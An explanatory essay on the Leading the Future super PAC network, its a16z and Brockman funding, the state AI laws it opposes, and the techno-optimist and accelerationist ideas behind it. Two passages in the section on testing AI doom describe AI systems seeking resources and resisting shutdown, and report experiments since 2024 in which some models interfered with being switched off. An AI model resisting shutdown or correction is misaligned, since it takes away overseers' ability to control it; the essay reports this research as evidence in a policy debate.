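# The techno-optimist and accelerationist ideas behind the Leading the Future super PAC network

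## The network and the AI rules it opposes

Leading the Future is a network of American political committees, launched in August 2025, that spends AI industry money on elections. It supports candidates who favour fast AI development and light regulation, and campaigns against those who want stricter rules. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The next largest are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and his wife, Anna.

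Andreessen's 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto," which predates the network, argues that technology and markets drive nearly all human progress and that slowing them does harm. This view is close to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants faster growth, above all in AI. The network could plausibly be an effort to advance these ideas in politics or, more simply, to protect a16z's financial interests. The firm has billions of dollars in AI and cryptocurrency ventures, and would have reason to fight regulation whatever its founders believed. How much weight each explanation deserves depends partly on who funds the network and which rules it opposes.

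### Committees and leaders

The lead committee, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It can buy advertisements for or against a candidate, which campaign finance law calls independent expenditures, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign finance law, dates the growth of independent expenditures to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. The group also calls for better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates.

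Most of the network's money enters through the lead committee, which passes it to two other super PACs. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones, mainly in primaries, though both also spent on the 2026 general election. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows transfers of $5 million to each in December 2025 and again in February 2026. The same rules apply to all three committees, so the split adds no legal powers, but it lets the network back candidates in both parties under names that suit each. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in October 2026 to support candidates who welcome data centres. Transformer records that it has spent $2.51 million, all for one Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

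Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns, is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt "social welfare" organisation, rather than a super PAC. Such groups may lobby freely and may also campaign in elections if that is not their primary activity. They do not have to disclose their donors, which is why critics call them "dark money" groups.

Two political consultants lead the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital strategy firm with many Republican clients, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Vlasto also advises Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for much of the new network's design.

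### Donors and totals

Published totals for the network run from about $75 million to more than $140 million, and the FEC filings explain much of the difference. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 shows $50.3 million in receipts: $25 million from a16z, $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans, $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity, and some bank interest. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the following quarter shows one more gift, $25 million from a16z.

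The committee's treasurer attributed half of each a16z gift to Andreessen and half to Horowitz because the money came through a partnership. Some accounts therefore credit the firm with $50 million and others credit each founder with $25 million, but these are the same donations. The paperwork does not show whether the gifts were meant to protect the firm's investments or to support the two men's convictions.

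Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in writer Molly White's election-spending tracker, includes gifts to the affiliates. As of December 2026, it still listed the lead committee's receipts as $75.1 million, the total reached in March.

| Donor | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, through a16z | $25 million | August 2025, February 2026 |
| Ben Horowitz, through a16z | $25 million | August 2025, February 2026 |
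| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | September 2025 |
| Ron Conway, investor | $500,000 | October 2025 |
| Perplexity | $100,000 | August 2025 |

With another $250,000 to American Mission, the gifts total about $75.9 million. Citation Needed's combined figure is $80.8 million, which appears to double-count a $5 million transfer from the lead committee to Think Big. The investor Joe Lonsdale, whom the founders named as a supporter at the launch, appears in neither of the lead committee's reports.

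The network's own figures are much higher. Its founders announced more than $100 million in commitments at the launch, and in April 2026 they said the whole network had raised over $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Public filings account for a little over half of the $140 million. Some of the rest may be held by Build American AI, where outsiders cannot see it, and some may have been only pledged. The network had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the second half never arrived, and in June 2026 Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more. Brockman has described the gift as personal, and OpenAI says that no outside political group represents its views.

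Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. Think Big spent $18.7 million of this, American Mission $16.3 million and Building the Future the rest. The tracker lists the network's remaining cash as zero, but Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it had just over $20 million in the bank after the November vote. Stan's figure is more plausible because $37.6 million is only half of what the network took in. The $37.6 million excludes overheads and gifts to state-level committees, including $3 million to American Mission's Florida arm.

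### What the founders said they wanted

The founders announced the network on 25 August 2025 in a press release, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). They promised to keep the United States the world leader in AI and to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep AI's benefits from reaching people. They objected to "unduly constraining or delaying AI development", which leaves room for constraints they consider justified. The network's super PACs would support candidates who shared its aims and oppose others, while its nonprofit side would develop policy, score legislators and answer "anti-innovation narratives". The network would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Moffatt and Vlasto described the stakes as "economic growth, national security, and global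 leadership".

The release does not mention Andreessen's manifesto, e/acc or any moral duty to accelerate, and it does not name a bill. The clearest early hint of a legislative goal came in a separate statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, in which Moffatt and Vlasto warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws*). Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, wrote at the same time that wrong policies risked "ceding the future of AI", and with it American economic strength and security.

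People who want federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, usually complain about a "patchwork" of state rules. Earlier that summer, a16z and OpenAI had both supported an attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. By April 2026 the network's leaders were saying they would judge candidates on their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI".

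*Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (Washington Post, 2025) reported that Leading the Future's backers wanted to "quash a philosophical debate" within the technology industry. It described the debate as one between "doomers", who think AI could come to threaten human survival and want regulation, and "boomers", who think the industry must accelerate without restrictions if society is to benefit. Andreessen had called the doomers' lobbying "doomer astroturf", meaning a fake grassroots movement. In an interview with the Post, Vlasto presented his faction's agenda as optimistic and forward-looking, and described the other camp as a formidable opponent that had spent a decade building think tanks. That camp gained its own network some months later, when Public First launched to counter Leading the Future. Its backers include the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive,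 Dario Amodei, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The framing of doomers against boomers is mostly the paper's, though Andreessen's remark supports it. Vlasto's talk of optimism fits that framing, but any industry would call itself optimistic. The same article also lists aims that require no philosophy, such as building data centres and protecting the use of copyrighted material to create AI tools. The release's omission of these ideas is weak evidence that they played no part, because consultants launching a bipartisan campaign would leave out a contentious manifesto even if every donor agreed with it.

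### How precautionary the rules are

Techno-optimists direct much of their criticism at the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restricting an activity before the harm is proven. People use the term for demands of very different strength. The weak form is only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, so a government that accepts it may still choose a mild measure, such as asking companies for information. Under the strong form, nobody may release a product until they have shown it to be safe, which is roughly how the United States treats new medicines. This moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, and it can delay a useful product for as long as the doubts last.

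Most of the rules that American states have adopted for the most advanced AI models are relatively weak. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) now similarly requires developers to describe their safety protocols publicly and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and have the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A company that fails to file its reports or lies in them faces a fine, but neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

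The RAISE Act was stronger when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. That version also barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. This went well beyond disclosure, because it could keep a product off the market. It still fell short of the strong form, since a developer could release a model on its own judgement and the state would have to show afterwards that the risk had been unreasonable.

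Technology companies lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, and they then replaced much of its text with language from California's law, as MultiState describes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments also removed the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the new revenue threshold and the reduced fines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the reporting deadlines with California's.

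| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million in computing costs for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death is imminent |
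| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| In force | Replaced before taking effect | 1 January 2027 | January 2026 |

All three versions cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, which few companies can afford. The revenue threshold narrows coverage further, excluding nearly every startup.

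The strong form, approval before release, exists only as a proposal. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's article "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). The bill conflicts with the network's programme both because it would require approval and because it would not override stronger state laws.

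When the network launched in August 2025, the RAISE Act awaiting Hochul's signature was the June version, which included the ban, so people who feared the Act would delay model releases could point to a real provision. That argument is much weaker against the amended Act, which lets a developer release a model as soon as it likes if it publishes the required documents. Yet the network went on to spend more against Alex Bores, the Act's co-author, than for or against any other candidate.

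The main remaining argument against the amended Act is the cost of complying with different rules in different states. Pozza and colleagues point to the gap between 72 hours and 15 days, and write that New York has created "another unique state standard" in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law. Hochul presented the same amendments as the solution, calling the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", in remarks that Andrews quotes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul's description is more accurate on the main provisions, since the two states now share a revenue threshold and the same fine for a first violation. But only preemption would prevent a third state from writing a very different law. Preemption by itself determines who makes the rules, not how strict they are, so a company that just wants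 uniform requirements can support it as readily as an accelerationist can.

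## Techno-optimism, accelerationism and the case against precaution

Andreessen made his moral case against slowing AI in two essays in 2023, about two years before the network launched. He told a podcast that he wrote the first, *Why AI Will Save the World*, because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

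The second essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto," followed in October and covers technology in general. Andreessen describes its outlook as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto's list of enemies, which includes socialism, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle, supports Meyer's claim that it is political. a16z was still drawing attention to the essay on 1 January 2026, four months after the network's launch, when it re-posted a conversation about it between Horowitz and Andreessen (2026).

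### The argument of the manifesto

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes mostly in short declarations that begin "We believe". Put in order, they make an argument of six steps:

1. Good things depend on growth. Societies that stop growing turn to fighting over what they already have, and then decline.
2. Technology is the only source of growth that can last. The other two sources are population, which is falling in developed countries, and natural resources, which have limits.
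3. Markets find uses for technology that planners cannot. Andreessen takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices bring it together, and no central office can.
4. AI is a "universal problem solver". Intelligence improves almost everything people do, so machines that add to it could find new cures and prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics.
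5. Delay therefore costs lives. When AI would have prevented a death, stopping that AI is "a form of murder".
6. The precautionary principle, which people use to justify such delays, is "deeply immoral".

Most economists would accept that lasting growth depends on technology. In the standard model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, so living standards stop rising unless the machines get better.

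The claim about planners is harder to reconcile with Andreessen's own examples. He praises President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which was a government target. He also credits technologists with the Green Revolution in farming and the internet, both of which relied on public or charitable money in their early years. If governments can sometimes pick the right technology to speed up, they might sometimes be right to slow one down.

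The argument is weakest at the fifth step. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", but this does not follow from AI saving lives overall. Drug trials delay good medicines but also keep dangerous ones off the market, and whether a trial is worth the delay depends on both effects. To rule out a similar trade-off for AI, Andreessen also needs to show that AI poses no serious danger that delay would reduce. He argues for something close to this in the earlier essay.

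### Whether AI doom is a testable claim

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen rejects the common fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposes to respond by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, for instance against cyberattacks and biological threats. He considers Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk, and sees it as a reason to develop AI faster.

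Andreessen makes two main arguments against the fear that AI will cause human extinction. First, he says the fear rests on a "category error". Evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, he argues, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it has no wants and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Second, he argues that the fear is unscientific, asking "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

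The usual argument that AI could be dangerous does not assume that AI is alive, so the toaster comparison does not answer it. The argument, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better with more resources and worse if someone switches it off. A capable enough system may therefore seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever its goal is. A chess program, for example, protects its king without wanting anything in the human sense.

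His point about testing is stronger, because nobody can run an experiment on extinction, and no evidence could disprove a forecast with no date or warning signs. But researchers can test parts of the claim, for example by giving a model a task, telling it that they are about to shut it down, and seeing whether it interferes. Several groups have done this since 2024, and some models did interfere, though in artificial settings. These results are evidence against the view that AI cannot act as if it had goals, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI could defeat human control.

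Andreessen's own forecast, that AI will never develop dangerous aims, is no easier to test in advance than his opponents' forecast. If nobody can test either one, the risk is uncertain, but his argument about delay requires it to be close to zero. He instead spends much of the passage on the motives of his opponents, whom he compares to an apocalypse cult.

### What the manifesto takes from effective accelerationism

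Some of the manifesto's vocabulary comes from e/acc. The movement's founding texts include *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published online in July 2022. Both names are pseudonyms, and Beff Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

Verdon and bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis associated with the physicist Jeremy England. It holds that matter continually supplied with energy from an outside source tends to rearrange itself to absorb that energy and release it as heat more effectively. They treat life as one such arrangement and intelligence as a refinement of it. They also count capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources towards the companies and other groups that use them best. They conclude that the universe favours futures with more intelligence and greater energy use, and that people should follow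 this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The physics supports much less than this. The notes appeal to a result that the chemist Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s, which in simplified form is:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(S/k)

Here P is the probability of a process running in each direction, S is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the forward process produces, and k is a constant. The more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run in reverse. The equation compares a process only with its own reversal, so it does not show that the future with the most entropy is the most likely one. It also does not give the speed of a process. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Even if physics did make a certain future more likely, people would still need a reason to want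 it.

Verdon and bayeslord also use biology to argue against regulation. They cite Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more, and infer that a civilisation should try many things at once. This is a reasonable case for letting startups experiment, because most of their failures harm few people. But it does not apply to an experiment that could kill everyone, since natural selection improves a species only if some of its members survive.

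The notes credit the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea of capitalism as intelligence. *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic commentary, traces the reference to a text in Land's collection *Fanged Noumena*. In the 1990s Land described technology and capitalism as one self-reinforcing process that was escaping human control. He wrote in the essay "Meltdown" that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Verdon and bayeslord are more optimistic, but they too say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay in living bodies.

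Andreessen acknowledges these influences in his list of "patron saints", which opens with the online names of Verdon and bayeslord and later includes Land. He says he believes in "accelerationism", which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He also takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land.

Andreessen leaves out the thermodynamics, however, and disagrees with Land about where the machine leads. "It serves us," he writes, and he hopes for a human population of 50 billion or more. An AI that replaced humanity could count as progress by the standards of the 2022 notes, but it would be a disaster by Andreessen's, because his case rests on human welfare. Evidence that AI endangers people should therefore matter more to him than to a strict follower of e/acc. But he gives little reason to think the machine will keep serving people once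 it is more intelligent than they are, which is the point in dispute.

### Did the precautionary principle begin with nuclear power?

According to Andreessen, people invented the precautionary principle to stop countries from building civilian nuclear plants in large numbers. Historians usually trace it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (principle of foresight) in West German environmental policy of the early 1970s. A 1974 air pollution law required industrial plant operators to take precautions against harmful emissions, as well as to prevent known dangers. German officials then promoted the idea in international talks on North Sea pollution, and the 1992 Rio Declaration spread a weak version of it worldwide.

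Andreessen's account of the precautionary principle's origin is wrong. West Germany's rule about precautions at nuclear plants came from the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, one of whose stated purposes was to promote nuclear power. In 1978 the country's constitutional court upheld the Act in a case about a new type of reactor, ruling that citizens had to accept the small risk that remained. France wrote the principle into its constitution in 2005, when reactors supplied more than three-quarters of its electricity.

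He could make a better case without it. Opponents of nuclear power used precautionary arguments, and public fear and stricter safety rules, along with high costs and slowing demand for electricity, helped stop construction in several countries. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution, so caution about reactors probably led to many deaths. But this example of harmful precaution involves a technology whose worst accidents were regional and whose risks engineers could estimate from decades of operation.

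### What Nordhaus measured

The manifesto also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its economic value. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

The number comes from Nordhaus's 2004 paper "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy", which covers American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Nordhaus compared the value of productivity gains with the profits companies made from them above a normal return on their capital. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains. Competitors soon copied most improvements, and customers received the rest, largely through lower prices.

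This is a good answer to people who say that only the owners of a technology benefit from it. But Nordhaus measured how innovators and everyone else divided the benefits, and did not subtract the harms. If a factory's new process poisons a river, the productivity figures include the cheaper goods but not the damage to the river. An average over half a century of ordinary innovation is also weak evidence of the worst harm that one new technology could do.

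The estimate can also support regulation. A company that keeps a fiftieth of the benefits of its innovations has too little reason to innovate, which is an argument for subsidising research. It also has too little reason to avoid causing a catastrophe, because it can lose only what it owns, however much everyone else loses. Nordhaus, who is best known for his work on climate change, recommends taxing carbon because markets do not charge polluters for the damage they cause.

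### What a year's delay would cost

The cost of delay is the best argument in the manifesto, and a simple calculation shows how far it goes. It needs four assumptions, which are illustrations rather than forecasts:

- **Benefit:** advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the world total.
- **Delay:** waiting a year loses one year of that benefit and has no other cost.
- **Catastrophe:** the disaster people fear would kill all 8 billion people alive.
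- **Values:** every death counts equally, and people not yet born do not count.

A year's delay breaks even when the expected number of lives it saves equals the number it costs:

8 billion × reduction in risk = 6 million

reduction in risk = 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points

Cutting the chance of everyone's death from 5% to 4.925% would be enough. The required reduction is larger if AI would save more people, but it stays below one percentage point even if AI would prevent nearly every death.

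| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 30 million, about half of all deaths | 0.375 percentage points |
| 60 million, nearly all deaths | 0.75 percentage points |

Counting future generations would lower these thresholds, and counting AI's other benefits, such as higher incomes, would raise them.

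Whether a delay could achieve such a reduction depends partly on how large the risk is. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, reports in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 put the chance that AI would kill everyone at 5–10% on average. If the risk is 5%, a one-year delay would have to remove only about 1/67 of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1%, the delay would have to remove three-quarters of it, and below 0.075% no one-year delay could be worthwhile on these assumptions.

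A techno-optimist can reply that no evidence supports these probabilities. The survey recorded opinions about an event that has never happened, and anyone who multiplies an invented probability by 8 billion can justify banning almost anything. This is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but it applies equally to the figure of 6 million lives, which nobody has measured either, and it doesn't justify setting the risk at zero.

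A reply that is harder to answer is that delay may not reduce the risk. Safety researchers may need the most advanced models to learn how to control them. Other countries may continue development, and if a less careful developer takes the lead, the delay will have made things worse. Supporters of a delay therefore have to explain what people would do with the time and how to stop others from getting ahead. They would have to make that case again for each further year, so the calculation cannot justify an indefinite halt.

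The argument also has little force against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which require paperwork from developers but do not make them wait for permission. If the paperwork delayed a model by a week, the same assumptions imply that about 115,000 lives would be lost, and that a 0.0014 percentage point reduction in risk would offset the loss. Requiring approval before release, as Senator Schiff proposes, could cause much longer delays, and the techno-optimist's objection to that is serious.

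### Buterin's case for defence first

Buterin wrote his essay a month after the manifesto appeared, and he agrees with much of it. He points out that the rise in life expectancy over the past century outweighs even the deaths from the world wars, and he thinks delaying technology by a decade would be extremely harmful. He shares e/acc's complaint that American regulators approve new drugs too slowly.

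He disagrees with Andreessen about how technology's direction is set. He argues that air pollution fell and the ozone layer began to recover because people decided to fix those problems through research, public pressure and treaties, not because of an automatic "techno-capital machine". He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses humans. Even if AI does not cause extinction, he fears it could let a handful of people control an entire country, using machines to watch the population and robots to replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

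Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, provided they do not concentrate power. Better air filters and faster vaccines, for example, would make pandemics less dangerous without compulsory lockdowns. Andreessen also recommends using AI for defence, but he wants to develop all AI as fast as possible, while Buterin wants defences to get ahead. The idea has attracted some investment. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by it, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Buterin.

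Defensive technologies are often difficult to identify. A program that finds security flaws helps both the person repairing them and the person exploiting them, and Buterin concedes that any classification will be imperfect. His environmental examples also differ from the extinction he worries about, which would be irreversible, because people had decades to notice and correct smog and ozone loss.

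AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might arrive before the defences were ready. In *d/acc* (2025) Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received. If they were right, he would support legal liability for people who use AI and for the companies that supply it. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way would be to build industrial AI hardware that stops working unless international bodies authorise it every week.

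He remained wary of regulation in general. He expected safety laws to exempt the military, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster. He also criticised SB 1047, a failed California bill, for defining dangerous models by their training cost, because that cost could fall quickly. A similar objection applies to the computation threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Verdon still rejects this approach. He and Buterin debated it in March 2026 on a podcast run by a16z's cryptocurrency arm, which summarised e/acc in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". The discussion began with thermodynamics, but according to a brief account by the crypto exchange MEXC, Verdon also made the political argument that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. This argument is easier to check than a claim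 about the will of the universe. The evidence is mixed, because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but anyone can download cheap ones. Like Andreessen, Verdon has a commercial interest in the answer, because he runs Extropic, a company that designs computing hardware for AI.

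## How the Little Tech agenda turned ideas into policy and election spending

Two months after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, his partner Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that a16z would start giving money to political candidates. The firm would judge candidates of either party by a single test, backing those who supported "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and opposing those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". He contrasted the internet rules of the 1990s, which he thought had protected consumers while letting the industry grow, with the regulation of nuclear power, which he thought had killed that industry. The post covers AI, cryptocurrency and biotechnology, all of which a16z invests in.

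Horowitz accepted that AI should obey the law, but rejected "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Lawmakers use the number of FLOPs that went into training a model as a rough measure of its size, and the usual threshold is 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about four quadrillion operations a second, according to a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*. At that speed, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the threshold.

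Anjney Midha, then a partner at the firm, compares FLOPs to the steel in a car, which gives some idea of the car's size but not of what it can do (Midha, 2024, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*). This criticism is fair. Horowitz's objection goes further, because a ban on regulating "methods of R&D" would rule out safety requirements during development even if lawmakers chose a good threshold.

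### The regulatory capture argument

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. They promise to support politicians who help startups, oppose those who do not, and work in good faith with anyone who is sympathetic but has concerns. A politician's party and views on other subjects would not matter.

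Their economic case rests on regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the established firms it is meant to govern. A large company can pay lawyers to comply with a complicated rule and lobbyists to help write it. A startup can do neither, so the rule keeps competitors out. The protected companies then have less reason to improve their products, productivity grows more slowly, and living standards stagnate. Politics becomes a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, which the manifesto also says happens when societies stop growing.

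Regulatory capture does happen. Between 1938 and 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it admitted no new major carriers. The connection to national decline is weaker. American productivity growth did slow in the 1970s, but it recovered for about a decade from the mid-1990s without a broad rollback of regulation. Software was also among the country's least regulated industries throughout the slowdown.

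Andreessen had already applied the idea to AI in his June 2023 essay, using a comparison that the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. During Prohibition, "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "Bootleggers" made fortunes selling it illegally. In AI, Andreessen's Baptists are people who fear extinction, and his Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved companies. He argues that the Bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which the largest banks kept growing. But those banks had lobbied against much of Dodd-Frank, so their later growth does not show that they wanted it.

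He had better evidence from the AI industry itself. A few weeks before the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a federal agency to license the most capable models, and licensing is the kind of barrier that protected the airlines.

Andreessen also counts paid AI safety researchers as Bootleggers. By that standard, an investor in AI companies who campaigns against AI rules is a Bootlegger too. Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. It is sensible to judge his arguments the same way.

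### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024, the argument turned to a California bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February, and the state Senate passed it 32–1 in May. In July, Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of such a model if someone fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on extra data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers had duties at each stage:

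- **Before training:** protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that included tests.
- **Before release:** assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and keep it off the market if the risk was unreasonable.
- **Afterwards:** hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be criminal for a person. The bill did not require developers to get a licence, but its ban on unreasonably risky releases made it much stronger than the disclosure laws that California and New York later adopted.

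a16z campaigned against it. Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and urged Californians to telephone their representatives. The senator answered in an open letter, Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, and a16z (2024) replied with a long legal critique on 2 August. Legislators amended the bill later that month. The last column of the table draws on the bill and on a sympathetic guide to it, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

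| a16z's objection | Wiener's reply | The bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could face criminal charges over their safety certifications | Perjury means a deliberate lie, not a mistaken prediction | No criminal penalties |
| Anyone who modified a large model would have duties | The bill covers large laboratories, not startups | No developer duties for fine-tuning that costs under $10 million |
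| The "kill switch" would discourage open models | It applies only to models a developer still controls | The same limit, in the definition of a shutdown |
| Developers would face new civil liability | Victims can already sue under existing law | Fines for most violations only after harm or an imminent threat |

The amendments at least partly addressed several of these complaints. Both sides overstated their case in the dispute over thresholds. Midha argued that better algorithms would soon let developers match the best models with far fewer operations, and that the bill would therefore cover many more companies. But a model that needs fewer operations is more likely to fall below the threshold, so better algorithms would have had the opposite effect. Cheaper chips would have pushed more models past 10^26 operations, but would also have brought the cost of many of them under $100 million,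 and the bill covered only models above both thresholds.

The August letter also listed three existing models, including GPT-4, as above the 3 × 10^25 threshold. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, but these three had reached it in their original training. However, a16z was right that some startups could spend $100 million. Several in its portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training, so Wiener's assurance that the bill covered only large laboratories was too broad.

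Open models were a harder problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download and adapt them. Nobody can recall a model after that, and SB 1047 required developers to consider what others might turn it into. Supporters answered in the FAQ *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish a model after testing it and making a reasonable judgement about its safety. A cautious company might still have withheld its models, and startups that built on them would have lost access. A rule aimed at large firms could have hurt small ones this way, though not through regulatory capture.

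Capture theory predicts that large AI companies would have welcomed SB 1047. But a16z's letter reports concerns from "nearly every major developer and investor", and OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected. Anthropic was a partial exception, judging after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Large companies may oppose state rules because they hope to write federal ones, as Andreessen could reply, but that would not make SB 1047 an example of capture.

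California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September, as a16z had wanted, but he rejected much of the firm's reasoning (Newsom, 2024). He shared its objection to defining danger by a model's cost and size, though his main worry was that the bill covered too little. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention startups or regulatory capture. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

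### From the veto to a federal plan

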